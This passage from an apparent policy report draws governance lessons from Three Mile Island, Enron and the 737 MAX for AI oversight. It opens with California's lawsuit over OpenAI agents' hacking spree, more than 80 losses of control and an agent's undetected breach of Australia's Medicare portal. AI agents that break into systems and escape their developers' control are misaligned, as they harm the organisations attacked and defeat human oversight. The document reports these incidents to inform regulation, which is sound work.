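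Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) quotes his complaint that the company answered subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", along with blog posts and redacted copies of letters to others. OpenAI had told the state about more than 80 losses of control, but Bonta says it would not describe all of them in detail. If he is right, the state had subpoena power and still could not get, within four months, the information that METR's reviewers had lacked.

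OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appeared to single it out over a problem that every major AI company had found. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, pointed to its detailed reports, the outside review and its stronger safeguards, and said it would keep working constructively with the attorney general. The objection to being singled out has some merit, since Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar problems. But it is a better argument for regulating all the companies than for excusing OpenAI, whose agents carried out the most serious attack any of them had disclosed. No court had ruled on the claims by early December.

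### The Medicare breach

One incident in the complaint involved the Australian government's health records. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into a data portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and the government did not find out until September. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reported that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", and that the government was planning stricter rules.

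The delay exposes a weakness in the American state laws. Under SB 53, reports go to an office in California, but a developer does not have to warn an organisation attacked by its model. Australia could pass its own reporting law, but it would have to enforce it against a company across the Pacific that may not know which country's systems its agents have reached.

### Whether EU rules cover unreleased models

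The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to meeting the act's requirements, sets the deadlines. Signatories, including OpenAI, have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

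These duties apply to models that a company has placed on the EU market, and the act exempts earlier research, testing and development. Under its preamble, a model used only for internal processes should not count as being on the market unless it is essential to a product or service for others or affects people's rights. OpenAI's research model was still in testing and had no planned release, so on a plain reading the act probably did not cover it.

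There are two arguments against that conclusion. The first is that the Commission's guidelines treat a model's life as beginning with its main training run, so a developer cannot ignore what happened in testing if it later sells the same model. This does not apply to a model that never goes on sale. The second, stronger argument concerns GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released that July. If Sol was already on the EU market, OpenAI may have had to report Sol's part in the attack, however small.

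The Commission would then have to decide whether the attack was serious enough to meet the act's definition, which covers grave harm to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights. Copying personal data might qualify, but copying a company's private code might not. Either way, the Commission could not have fined OpenAI at the time of the disclosure, because its power to fine developers of general models began 12 days later, on 2 August 2026.

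SB 53 deals with unreleased models more simply. Its definition of an incident applies whether or not the developer has put the model on the market, and it requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally.

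## Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

Most of the measures that followed the Hugging Face break-in are only months old, so older industries offer better evidence of what lasts. After the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979, American nuclear companies set up an organisation through which they still inspect one another's plants 47 years later.

### The accident and the Kemeny Commission

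Early on 28 March 1979, pumps that fed water to the steam generators of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania stopped working. The reactor shut down automatically and a relief valve opened to lower the pressure. The valve then stuck open, and cooling water escaped for more than two hours. A light on the control panel showed only that the valve had received a signal to close, but the operators thought it meant the valve had closed. They also misread another instrument and thought the system held too much water, so they cut back the emergency pumps. About half the reactor core melted. According to *Three Mile Island*, a review by Congress's audit office, the GAO, several studies concluded that the radiation had a negligible effect on people's physical health.

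President Jimmy Carter appointed a commission led by John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College. That October, the commission reported that the fundamental problems were with people, procedures and institutions more than with equipment. The stuck valve would have caused only a minor incident if the operators had left the emergency pumps running. But their training had not prepared them for this failure, and their written procedures were unclear.

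The industry had also failed to pass on a warning. In September 1977 the same kind of valve had stuck open at Davis-Besse, a similar plant in Ohio, and the operators had made the same mistake. The reactor was running at low power and suffered no serious damage. Engineers at the company that built both reactors wanted it to send customers clearer instructions, but none reached Three Mile Island in time. GAO found that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, had also known about many of the deficiencies for some time but did not consider most of them important.

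The NRC responded by placing at least two of its inspectors at every plant, expanding a programme it had begun before the accident. It also required plants to report serious events immediately and staffed an emergency centre around the clock. Carter rejected the Kemeny Commission's proposal to replace the NRC's five commissioners with a single administrator.

### How the industry inspects itself

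The commission also told the industry to set and police its own safety standards. Utilities had already announced the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) when the commission reported, and it opened in December 1979. The accident clearly prompted INPO's creation, but the commission's recommendation did more to shape INPO than to start it.

INPO describes its methods in a chapter of the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, published in May 2026. A full review of a plant involves 18 to 25 people, many of them on loan from other plants. They watch maintenance work, test operators in simulated emergencies and compare what they see with INPO's standards, which often go beyond federal rules. INPO rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5, tells the utility's chief executive the result in person and follows up on the problems it found.

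The ratings are confidential, and members may not pass the reports to outsiders. But *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the main study of INPO, by the political scientist Joseph Rees, describes a closed session at the annual conference where INPO's president presents the plants' ratings to the heads of the utilities. A chief executive with a badly run plant is therefore in the room when its rating is presented to the people whose businesses it endangers.

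A bad rating can also raise a utility's insurance premiums. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) explains that Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), an insurer the utilities jointly own, receives INPO's reports and uses them in setting premiums. NEIL insures only INPO members, and INPO can suspend a utility that refuses to fix serious problems, which would put its insurance at risk.

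The utilities pay for all this and their chief executives sit on INPO's board, so INPO has a conflict of interest much like that of an auditor paid by the company it audits. Its accreditation of plants' training programmes is better protected from this conflict. *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (Gallier, 2026) reports that panels of five make the accreditation decisions, and three of the five members must come from outside the nuclear utilities. The NRC also checks the accreditation process every year because plants use accreditation to meet a federal training rule.

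### Peach Bottom

INPO's best-documented confrontation with a member was with Philadelphia Electric, over the Peach Bottom plant it ran in Pennsylvania. INPO's president, Zack Pate, set out the history in a confidential letter to the utility's board. Austin (1988), the utility's president, forwarded the letter to the NRC.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 1984 | INPO finds declining performance and warns the chief executive |
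| December 1985 | INPO gives the plant a 5, its lowest rating |
| October 1986 | INPO raises the rating to 4 |
| 31 March 1987 | The NRC orders the plant to shut down |
| September 1987 | INPO lowers the rating to 5 again |
| 11 January 1988 | Pate writes to the board |
| 3 February 1988 | The company's president resigns |
| April 1989 | The NRC allows the plant to restart |

INPO privately pressed the company for more than two years before the shutdown. It inspected the plant more often than usual, and Pate wrote to the chief executive and met him. The company produced improvement plans and reorganised its managers, but the operators' behaviour did not improve.

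In late 1986 the Philadelphia Electric Company hired six engineers from General Electric to work alongside the operators and make them more professional. The engineers reported misconduct to managers and, when that had no effect, to the NRC. Witnesses later told the company's investigators that operators had played video games and held rubber-band fights in the control room. On one occasion everyone in the room was asleep. The NRC closed the plant because it "no longer had reasonable assurance" that the company would run it safely, according to the NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988).

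The company still blamed the operators. When INPO's inspectors presented more problems in October 1987, the chief executive asked why they were telling him this when he had just reorganised. Pate then bypassed him and wrote to the board. He called the situation "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation" and blamed senior management, none of whom appeared to have been held accountable. INPO also asked the company to send copies of the letter to NEIL, the plant's co-owners and the NRC.

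Austin accepted full responsibility on management's behalf when he forwarded the letter on 29 January. According to testimony by Three Mile Island Alert (2019), a campaign group, he resigned five days later, after INPO's criticism had become public. Trout, citing Rees, says INPO forced out both the chief executive and the chief operating officer by leaking damaging information to the NRC. Pate's letter shows a more open approach, in which INPO asked the company itself to hand over the criticism.

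INPO had correctly diagnosed the management problem in 1984, but stopping the plant took the NRC's order and the engineers' complaints. The insurance link did not solve the problem either, although NEIL had been entitled to INPO's reports on Peach Bottom since November 1984. INPO had much more influence once the reactors were shut, because the company needed the NRC's permission to restart. The shutdown cost the company about $250 million, including its share of a $1.25 million fine, according to the Los Angeles Times article *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*.

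Pate's letter also shows why an industry inspector and an outside watchdog can disagree. He thought the company was adding so many independent monitors that it would weaken the managers who were supposed to be in charge. He wrote that the operators resented the General Electric engineers and had probably behaved worse because of it. But those engineers were in the control room every shift and reported what they saw, while nothing in Pate's history suggests that INPO's visiting inspectors ever found anyone asleep.

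### How much safer the plants became

The plants' safety record improved greatly. An American reactor with a safety problem can shut down automatically or be shut down by its operators. According to the NRC's 2009 *Fact Sheet on Plant Safety Performance After the TMI-2 Accident*, unplanned shutdowns fell from more than 500 in 1985 to about 50 in 2007, or roughly one every two years per reactor. Events with serious safety implications fell from almost 2.5 per plant to 0.1 over the same period, and workers' total radiation dose fell by more than 80 percent.

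It is much harder to say how much of this INPO achieved, because every American utility with a nuclear plant belongs to it, leaving no non-members for comparison. The NRC's fact sheet credits the regulator's own reforms and does not mention INPO. *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), a report from the industry's lobby group, NEI, credits the utilities, the NRC, INPO and a shift towards regulating according to risk.

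Deregulation may also explain some of the fall in shutdowns, but most of the fall came earlier. *Nuclear Plants Get High Marks* (1996), in Public Utilities Fortnightly, gives an industry figure of almost 90 percent for the drop between 1980 and 1995. Many states opened their electricity markets to competition from the late 1990s, and a plant that kept shutting down then lost its owner money. In 2012 the economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram linked deregulation and the accompanying mergers to a 10 percent improvement in reactors' operating performance.

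The age of the reactors fits those dates better. Many were new in the early 1980s, and new plants tend to shut down more often while their staff find faults and gain experience. Several troubled reactors also closed permanently in the 1990s, which improved the average of the rest. The NRC's reforms and INPO's inspections began at almost the same time, so their effects cannot be separated by date. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) cites a 1998 MIT study that modelled INPO's influence and found that it reduced unexpected shutdowns. INPO most likely contributed substantially, alongside the other causes.

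The improvement has lasted. NukeWorker's *Operating Reactor Scrams*, a tally on a website for people in the industry, lists 779 shutdowns from 2011 to mid-2026, or about 50 a year. Operators started 315 of them by hand.

### Hostages of each other

Rees argues that INPO has influence because the public and politicians do not distinguish much between nuclear companies. An accident at the worst plant therefore threatens the owner of the best, which gives good operators a selfish reason to police bad ones. Even if the industry was already in decline before Three Mile Island, owners had reason to fear another accident because they had billions of dollars invested in plants that a frightened public might want closed.

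A shared reputation can also give companies a reason to hide problems. According to Trout, the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, and damaging evidence about both companies began to emerge. Other plant owners pressed the two companies to settle, and they did. The settlement protected the industry's reputation by keeping safety information from the public.

Critics of INPO's secrecy make a similar complaint. In 1984 the Critical Mass Energy Project, a group critical of nuclear power, asked the NRC for safety reports that INPO had voluntarily given the agency. A federal appeals court ruled in 1992 that the NRC could withhold them. INPO argues that people speak more freely in confidence, which is also the argument for keeping the NTSB's reports out of lawsuits. INPO promises to make sure the NRC learns of any violation of federal rules that INPO discovers and the utility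 fails to report. But people living near Peach Bottom had no way to learn that the industry's inspectors had given the plant their lowest rating 15 months before it closed.

Davis-Besse is the hardest case for Rees's argument. In March 2002 workers at the plant found a cavity in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through a cracked fitting and eaten through about six inches of steel, leaving only a thin stainless steel lining to hold in the pressure. The damage had developed over several years, despite INPO's regular visits and the NRC's resident inspectors. The NRC had wanted the plant to shut for an inspection by the end of 2001, but let its owner, FirstEnergy, run it until February. The NRC's inspector general later found that concern about the company's costs had influenced that decision.

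FirstEnergy paid the NRC $5.45 million and agreed in 2006 to pay another $28 million to avoid prosecution, admitting that employees had misled the regulator. Fear of an accident that would hurt the whole industry had not stopped the company from taking the risk, and INPO could not use peer pressure to get the hole fixed because nobody had reported it. The case also shows that shutdown statistics are an incomplete measure of safety, since a reactor can run smoothly while its lid corrodes.

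INPO did learn from such failures. In 2003 it began specialised inspections for leaks and corrosion of this kind, which it has since extended to other equipment. In 2004 it published *Principles for a Strong Nuclear Safety Culture*.

### What has lasted

INPO has lasted decades longer than the alarm that led to its creation. It has a budget of about $110 million, mostly from members' dues, and about 375 staff, including those on loan. In 2025 it expected to borrow another 650 people for short assignments. It also survived after some of its members began competing with each other, and those members continued to share safety lessons. The federal agencies in Peters and Hogwood's study similarly outlasted the public's interest.

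But INPO has reduced its demands on plants with good records. Since 2021, the team that visits a plant midway between full reviews can be as small as four people. Gallier reports that almost 70 percent of plants are now in the category that gets the least attention, and that INPO wants 90 percent there by 2030. INPO says continuous data from the plants lets it concentrate on those most likely to decline. That is a sensible use of inspectors if the data reveals problems early enough, but the corrosion at Davis-Besse went unnoticed for years while the plant seemed to be running well.

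Government rules have proved easier to weaken. After three reactors melted down at Fukushima in 2011, the NRC ordered American plants to obtain portable pumps and generators for extreme emergencies. Its staff later drafted a permanent rule that would also have required plants to protect this equipment against newly calculated flood and earthquake risks. In January 2019 the commissioners voted 3–2 to remove that requirement and deal with those risks plant by plant. The equipment remained compulsory, so the rollback affected the part of the reform that was still unfinished eight years after the accident.

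President Trump ordered broader changes in May 2025, telling the NRC to speed up licensing and reconsider its radiation limits. That July, the industry's *Accelerating NRC Reform* (NEI, 2025) recommended many reforms, including streamlining the NRC's research and investigations offices. Safety engineers Guerra and Khlaaf warned that political pressure would distort how the NRC weighs costs and benefits and might expose the public to more radiation.

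By April 2026 the NRC was moving resources from oversight to licensing and planned fewer plant inspections. Camacho reports that its chair, Ho Nieh, justified many of these plans by pointing to the industry's strong safety culture. Nieh called INPO's assessments far more intrusive than anything the NRC does. But INPO's influence has depended partly on the NRC. Trout cites Rees and fellow researcher Neil Gunningham, who argue that companies keep up self-regulation because they fear stricter government regulation. Peach Bottom supports their argument, since its managers resisted INPO until the NRC closed the plant. If the NRC relies on INPO and inspects less, INPO may gradually become less effective.

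INPO also has to recruit companies that did not experience Three Mile Island. Of nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactors, only one had joined INPO's programme for suppliers by April 2026. An adviser to Aalo Atomics, one of the other eight, said it was too early to commit without knowing how the NRC would oversee small commercial reactors. Others expected to join or said they might. Nuclear News' *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO* reported the first such membership in 2026. Membership is voluntary, and if Rees is right, an accident at a company outside INPO would still harm those inside it.

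### Proposals for an INPO for AI

Trout, who works for a company that insures AI risks, argues that frontier AI developers are hostages of each other too. One careless company could turn the public against all of them, but it would keep most of the profit from cutting corners. Even among well-meaning developers, if each decides alone whether a system is safe to release, the most overconfident one decides for everybody. Trout sees a possible start in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, but thinks it has "a very long way to go" before it resembles INPO.

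He therefore wants governments to require insurance, an idea he also explored in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024). A few leading developers would have to buy at least about $2 billion of cover against specified catastrophes. They could not use an insurer owned by a single developer, because it would have little reason to resist its owner's risk-taking. Ideally the developers would jointly own an insurer, as the utilities own NEIL, and that insurer would inspect them and pay for safety research.

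Trout acknowledges a substantial case against relying on insurers. The legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz have documented insurers that underpriced policies to win customers or encouraged clients to tick boxes and conceal information. Three Mile Island's owner also had liability insurance before the accident. Trout replies that investors owned that insurer, and that nearly all the best-known successes involve insurers owned by their customers. He concedes that insurers have been bad at pricing dangers they had not imagined, such as the attacks of September 11.

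*Beyond Training* (2026) ranks self-regulation by AI companies as the weakest of four approaches, because companies cannot credibly certify themselves. This criticism applies more to purely voluntary promises than to Trout's plan, since the ranking excludes schemes with independent auditors or accredited laboratories. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that researchers who study domestic safety rules are generally optimistic about borrowing from industries such as nuclear power.

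The oil industry has tried to copy INPO. According to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010), the presidential commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon spill considered recommending a similar body, and the commission's co-chairman, Bill Reilly, said such a body would have to supplement strong federal regulation. The commission's final report warned against giving the job to the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's main lobby group, but the institute set up the Center for Offshore Safety in 2011. To protect its credibility, INPO does not lobby for nuclear power.

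An AI version of INPO would also lack a regulator like the NRC behind it. When Peach Bottom's managers ignored INPO, the NRC could keep their reactors shut for two years. The White House accord gives nobody the power to stop a developer that ignores its auditor.

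## Company auditing after Enron

The utilities that INPO inspects also fund it. Similarly, every company listed on an American stock exchange pays the accounting firm that checks its accounts, and investors depend on those checks. In 2001 and 2002, the energy company Enron and the telecoms company WorldCom collapsed after the same firm, Arthur Andersen, had approved their false accounts. Congress responded by creating a public body to inspect auditors, which survived a 2025 attempt to abolish it.

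### Enron and Arthur Andersen

Enron used partnerships to keep debts and losses out of its accounts. In autumn 2001 it admitted that it had overstated its profits since 1997, and it filed for bankruptcy on 2 December. Its auditor, Andersen, had approved the accounts every year.

In 2000 Enron paid Andersen $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. Andersen had also taken over much of Enron's internal auditing, the checks a company makes on its own books, so it was partly reviewing its own work. These fees were small compared with Andersen's worldwide revenue of about $9 billion, but they mattered a great deal to the Houston office and the partner in charge there. In February 2001 senior partners discussed whether to keep Enron as a client. They were worried about its accounting but thought its fees could reach $100 million a year, and they decided to keep it. The next month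 Enron complained about an Andersen specialist who had objected to its accounting, and Andersen took the specialist off its Enron work.

Andersen's staff shredded Enron documents when the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, began asking questions that October. A jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in June 2002, and the firm stopped auditing public companies that August. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the business.

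### How a stalled reform passed

Arthur Levitt, the SEC's chairman, had tried in 2000 to stop audit firms from selling consulting to the companies they audited. Members of Congress from both parties backed the firms, and he settled for a narrower rule that November. *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance* (Romano, 2005) notes that Levitt had to leave two services out of the ban. One was internal auditing, which Andersen was doing for Enron. The rule did make companies publish what they paid their auditors.

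After Enron's collapse, the House passed a fairly mild Republican bill in April 2002 by 334 votes to 90. Progress stalled in the Senate banking committee, whose Democratic chairman, Paul Sarbanes, took until the end of May to agree on a stricter bill with his own party. He then had to win over Mike Enzi, a Republican and the Senate's only certified public accountant, who wanted practising accountants to be eligible for the new oversight board. Sarbanes agreed to allow up to two, and the committee approved the bill 17–4 in mid-June.

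A week later WorldCom admitted hiding $3.8 billion of expenses. The stock market was falling, and congressional elections were four months away. The Senate passed Sarbanes's bill 97–0 on 15 July, House Republicans gave up most of their own version, and President George W. Bush signed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act on 30 July.

WorldCom's admission probably explains why the stricter version of the bill won so quickly, but it came too late to shape most of the bill's content. That content came largely from Levitt and his former chief accountant, who advised the Democrats. In Kingdon's terms, they were policy entrepreneurs with a ready solution that had failed less than two years earlier.

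### What the act required

| Subject | Before | Under the act |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight of auditors | State licences and a part-time board that audit firms dominated | A full-time public board that registers, inspects and disciplines auditors |
| Other services | Limits on some | A ban on selling most consulting to audit clients |
| Choice of auditor | Often left to management | A committee of independent directors hires and pays the auditor |
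| Lead audit partner | Seven years at most, under the profession's own rules | Five years at most |
| Executives | Signed the annual report | Personally certify each annual and quarterly report, with prison possible for a knowingly false one |
| Internal controls | A duty since 1977 to have adequate ones | Management reports on whether they work, and the auditor checks |

The new body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), is a private non-profit corporation with public powers. The SEC appoints its five members and approves its budget. Its funding comes mainly from a compulsory fee on listed companies and stockbrokers, so Congress does not vote on it each year and no audit firm can withhold it.

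PCAOB inspectors choose a sample of a firm's audits and review the working papers to see whether the auditors had enough evidence for their opinion. They inspect firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and the others at least every three years. The board must publish a report on each inspection, but it keeps criticisms of a firm's quality controls secret if the firm fixes the problems within a year.

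Congress left the client paying the auditor, but tried to weaken the conflict of interest by taking the hiring decision away from the managers whose accounts the auditor checks, and by removing much of the extra income a compliant auditor could hope for. The ban on other services clearly affected fees. According to *SOX after Ten Years* (Coates and Srinivasan, 2014), non-audit services fell from almost 51 percent of clients' payments to their auditors in 2002 to about 21 percent in 2005, and stayed near that level.

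Changing the partner every five years leaves the audit firm in place, and a new partner may hesitate to reject a colleague's work. The PCAOB suggested requiring companies to change audit firms and received 630 public comments. In 2013 the House voted to bar it from imposing such a rule. The bill went no further, but the PCAOB dropped the idea.

Section 404 caused the most complaints. It covers internal controls, which are routines that prevent error and theft, such as requiring two people to approve a payment. The act made companies disclose serious weaknesses in their controls and relied on investors to react, but it left the choice of controls to the companies. Johnstone and colleagues, whose work Coates and Srinivasan review, found 733 companies that disclosed such a weakness in the three years to 2006. Most fixed it within a year, but 30 percent were still reporting the same weakness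 after three years. Disclosure was also incomplete, since only about a third of the companies that had to make a major correction to their accounts had warned investors of a weakness beforehand.

### Whether inspection improved audits

About half of the smaller audit firms (607 of 1,233) stopped auditing public companies after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. A 2011 study by DeFond and Lennox, described by Coates and Srinivasan, found that the firms that left had done worse work than those that stayed. The auditors who replaced them were also more likely to warn that a client might not survive. The PCAOB may therefore have improved audits partly by driving out weak firms before it inspected them.

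Auditors also began to catch a larger share of fraud. In one study, they were the first to detect 6 percent of corporate frauds before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act and 24 percent afterwards. But Andersen's collapse would have made auditors at the surviving firms more careful even without inspectors.

The act covered nearly all large American companies at once, so researchers looked abroad for a comparison. Foreign companies listed in the United States also need an auditor registered with the PCAOB, but some governments would not let its inspectors in. In *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (2016), Phillip Lamoreaux compared auditors the PCAOB could inspect with those it could not. Auditors open to inspection warned more often that a client might not survive and reported more weaknesses in controls, and their clients manipulated profits less. The two groups had shown no observable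 difference before inspections began, and the gap appeared whether or not a country had its own audit regulator. This is the best evidence that inspection itself matters, although countries that bar foreign inspectors may differ in other ways that affect auditors.

The benefit seems to extend to companies outside American law. *Does the PCAOB international inspection program improve audit quality* (Fung, Raman and Zhu, 2017) studied companies in 55 countries that had no American listing but used auditors registered with the PCAOB. Audits improved after the auditor's first inspection, beyond any improvement from the threat of inspection alone. Shroff's *Real Effects of Financial Reporting Quality and Credibility* used the same spillover to compare companies whose auditors had been inspected with similar companies whose auditors had not.

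Inspected audit firms still failed badly. Several banks received clean audit reports shortly before they collapsed in 2008. Deloitte, for example, gave Bear Stearns a clean report about six weeks before it collapsed.

### "Quack" governance?

Romano, a law professor at Yale, called the act's corporate governance rules "quack". She objected to four of them: independent audit committees, the ban on auditors selling other services to the companies they audit, executive certification, and the ban on company loans to executives. In her account, Congress passed old proposals in a panic, with little debate, and ignored research showing that they would not work. Of 25 studies on whether selling other services made audits worse, 19 did not support a ban, and three of those found that audits improved. An expert panel had also examined 126 audits in 2000. In 37 of them, the auditor had sold the client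 services other than tax work, and the panel found no case where this harmed the audit.

These results are strong evidence that consulting did not compromise the typical audit, but weaker evidence about rare disasters. If 8 percent of such audits were compromised, a sample of 37 would include none of them about one time in twenty, and a single failure like Enron can cost investors tens of billions of dollars. Romano also did not extend her criticism to the PCAOB, so even if she is right about all four rules, that does not weaken the case for inspecting auditors.

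Brown (2006), in *Criticizing the Critics*, conceded that Congress had drafted the act unevenly and had not vetted it in the usual way. But he thought critics attacked it so fiercely less because of these flaws than because it challenged a theory popular with academics, that competition between states produces good company law.

Coates and Srinivasan reviewed more than 120 studies and found the research inconclusive on whether the act's benefits exceeded its costs. They agreed with Romano that researchers had found little sign of harm from auditors selling other services to their clients. They rejected the broader complaint that Congress had taken company law away from the states. Of 1,293 decisions by courts in Delaware, where many large companies are registered, only 15 mentioned the act, and none held a director liable for breaching a standard it created. Accounts had become more reliable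 since 2002, but researchers could not show how much of the improvement came from the act.

Their review also bears on Romano's proposal to make the four rules optional and to require periodic review of any law passed in an emergency. The direct costs of section 404 were easy to count. *Fortune* 1000 companies spent an average of $5.9 million each in the first year. The benefit, preventing fraud, is far harder to measure. A review after five years would have had good figures for the costs but almost none for the benefits, so it might have led Congress to weaken the act too much.

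The act did allow some correction without Congress having to amend it. The PCAOB's first standard for checking controls, from 2004, was elaborate and expensive. In 2007 the board replaced it with one that let auditors concentrate on the main risks, and costs then fell by about a quarter.

### Exemptions and stolen lists

Congress and the SEC have narrowed Section 404 the most. The SEC repeatedly postponed the auditor's check of internal controls for companies worth less than $75 million, and Congress permanently exempted them in 2010. In 2012 Congress also exempted most newly listed companies for up to five years. In 2020 the SEC exempted another group of companies with annual revenue under $100 million.

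The case for sparing small companies was reasonable. The economist Peter Iliev compared companies just above and just below the $75 million line. For those above it, compliance raised audit fees by 86 percent, and their accounts became more cautious. But small companies' share prices rose when the SEC postponed their deadline, so their investors evidently thought the check cost more than it was worth. The result does not apply to large companies, which can spread the cost more widely and do far more damage.

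A scandal at KPMG, one of the four big firms left after Andersen's collapse, exposed a weakness in the inspections. KPMG had been getting poor inspection results, and in 2015 it hired a PCAOB employee who brought a confidential list of the audits that inspectors planned to examine. Contacts still at the PCAOB leaked more lists in 2016 and 2017. Senior partners had staff go back over the listed audits before the inspectors arrived. KPMG reported the leak in 2017 and dismissed those involved, and in 2019 it paid a $50 million fine, which also covered cheating by its auditors on training exams. The partners cared about inspection results, but they found it easier to prepare the listed audits for inspection than to improve all their audits.

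### The PCAOB in late 2026

In 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have abolished the PCAOB, but the Senate removed that provision. The SEC then replaced all but one of the board's members. CFO Dive reported that the SEC also cut the pay of the board's chair by 52 percent and other members' by 42 percent, while SEC chairman Paul Atkins called the board's mission "crucial". The PCAOB's *Statement in Support of the Board’s 2026 Budget* put that budget at $362.1 million, 9.4 percent less than the year before. The board has approved $350 million for 2027, which the SEC still had to clear in late November (Umesh 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*). Without adjusting for inflation, that is nearly twice the $180 million that Coates and Srinivasan gave for the board's budget in 2014.

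The board kept its legal powers but planned to use some of them less. Its new strategy focuses investigations on misconduct that causes demonstrable financial damage, which could exclude bad audits that have not yet cost anyone money. Cohn (2026) reports in *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* that in August the board planned to close its Office of the Investor Advocate within weeks. Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules* describes a proposal to drop a 2024 requirement that the largest firms have an outside expert evaluate their quality controls.

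The latest inspection results are harder to interpret. In the 2024 inspections, 20 percent of the Big Four's sampled audits had serious deficiencies. In 2025, 8 percent did, and Ernst & Young's rate fell from 28 to 5 percent. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) puts the odds that chance explains the Big Four's overall improvement at 1 in 14,000. The author suspects that the new board, or the SEC, removed findings after firms objected, and notes that the four reports were dated up to nine weeks apart, while the previous year's all had the same date.

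The author admits that this is speculation. The firms had been improving for two years, and inspectors may have chosen easier audits. But the process is confidential, so investors can't tell better auditing from softer inspection. Congress could ask for the draft reports, and Democrats, who take control of both houses in January 2027, may be more interested in doing so.

### What AI auditing has borrowed

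Some researchers have looked to company auditing for ideas about AI. In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) compared audit systems in finance, health and environmental protection, and concluded that audits alone were unlikely to make AI developers accountable and that much depended on the design of the institutions around the audits. In *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards*, Manheim and colleagues (2024) drew partly on financial accounting to argue for a permanent board that would write and update auditing methods.

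Current AI measures copy parts of the auditing system set up after Enron. Illinois requires a yearly outside audit, and California will have a register of AI auditors. The draft Great American AI Act comes closest to creating an equivalent of the PCAOB, the board that oversees US company auditors, because a federal office would license and discipline the organisations that check AI developers.

The biggest omission is routine inspection of the auditors' work, the post-Enron reform with the best evidence behind it. Neither the White House accord nor California's register requires a public body to recheck a sample of finished audits. Under the accord, a committee of independent directors receives the outside auditor's findings, but the accord does not require the committee to hire the auditor, so managers could still choose who checks them. It also doesn't stop an auditor from selling the developer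 other services. Romano's evidence suggests that selling other services matters less than it seems, but her studies covered a profession with settled standards and many clients. An AI auditor may have only half a dozen possible customers, and losing one would hurt it much more than losing Enron would have hurt Andersen.

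## Aircraft certification after the Boeing 737 MAX crashes

In American aircraft certification, the manufacturer's own employees do much of the government's checking. This arrangement, called delegated certification, gives the checkers less independence than outside auditors, who depend on their clients for fees but work for a different firm. It was criticized after two nearly new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, killing 346 people. Congress tightened the arrangement in 2020 but relaxed one of the new rules two years later. By July 2026 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, had restored a power it had taken from Boeing after the crashes.

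### How an airliner gets approved

The FAA issues a type certificate for an aircraft design once the manufacturer has shown, through analysis, ground tests and flight tests, that the design meets the safety regulations. Each finished plane then needs its own FAA airworthiness certificate, which confirms that the plane is safe to operate.

A manufacturer that modifies an old design can apply for an amended certificate. It then has to assess only the parts it changed and anything they affect. The FAA first certified the 737 in 1967 and approved the MAX as an amendment in March 2017. The FAA also excused Boeing from fitting a modern alerting system, which helps pilots decide which of several simultaneous warnings to deal with first. Boeing had argued that fitting one would be impractical and expensive.

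Most aviation regulators delegate some certification work because manufacturers have expertise that governments lack. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by experts from ten aviation authorities and NASA, shows how far the FAA relied on Boeing. About 1,500 people worked in the Boeing unit that acted on the FAA's behalf. The FAA office supervising them had 45 staff, including 24 engineers. The FAA initially let the unit accept about 40 percent of the MAX's certification plans and handed over more as the project went on.

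Boeing paid these employees, but they were supposed to represent the FAA. When Boeing surveyed them in 2016, 39 percent of respondents said they perceived "undue pressure", and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it.

### MCAS and the two crashes

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted in a different position, which tended to raise the nose in some conditions. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down without any command from the pilots by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. MCAS relied on one of the plane's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle at which the wing meets the air. If that sensor wrongly showed the nose too high, MCAS would push it down, and could do so again after the pilots had corrected it.

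This happened on a Lion Air flight to Jakarta on 28 October 2018. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit told the crew to cut the electrical power to the stabiliser, and they landed safely. The captain reported several warnings to the maintenance staff but did not mention cutting the power. The next day, with another crew flying the same plane, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the plane crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight from Addis Ababa. The plane crashed six minutes after takeoff, killing all 157 people on board.

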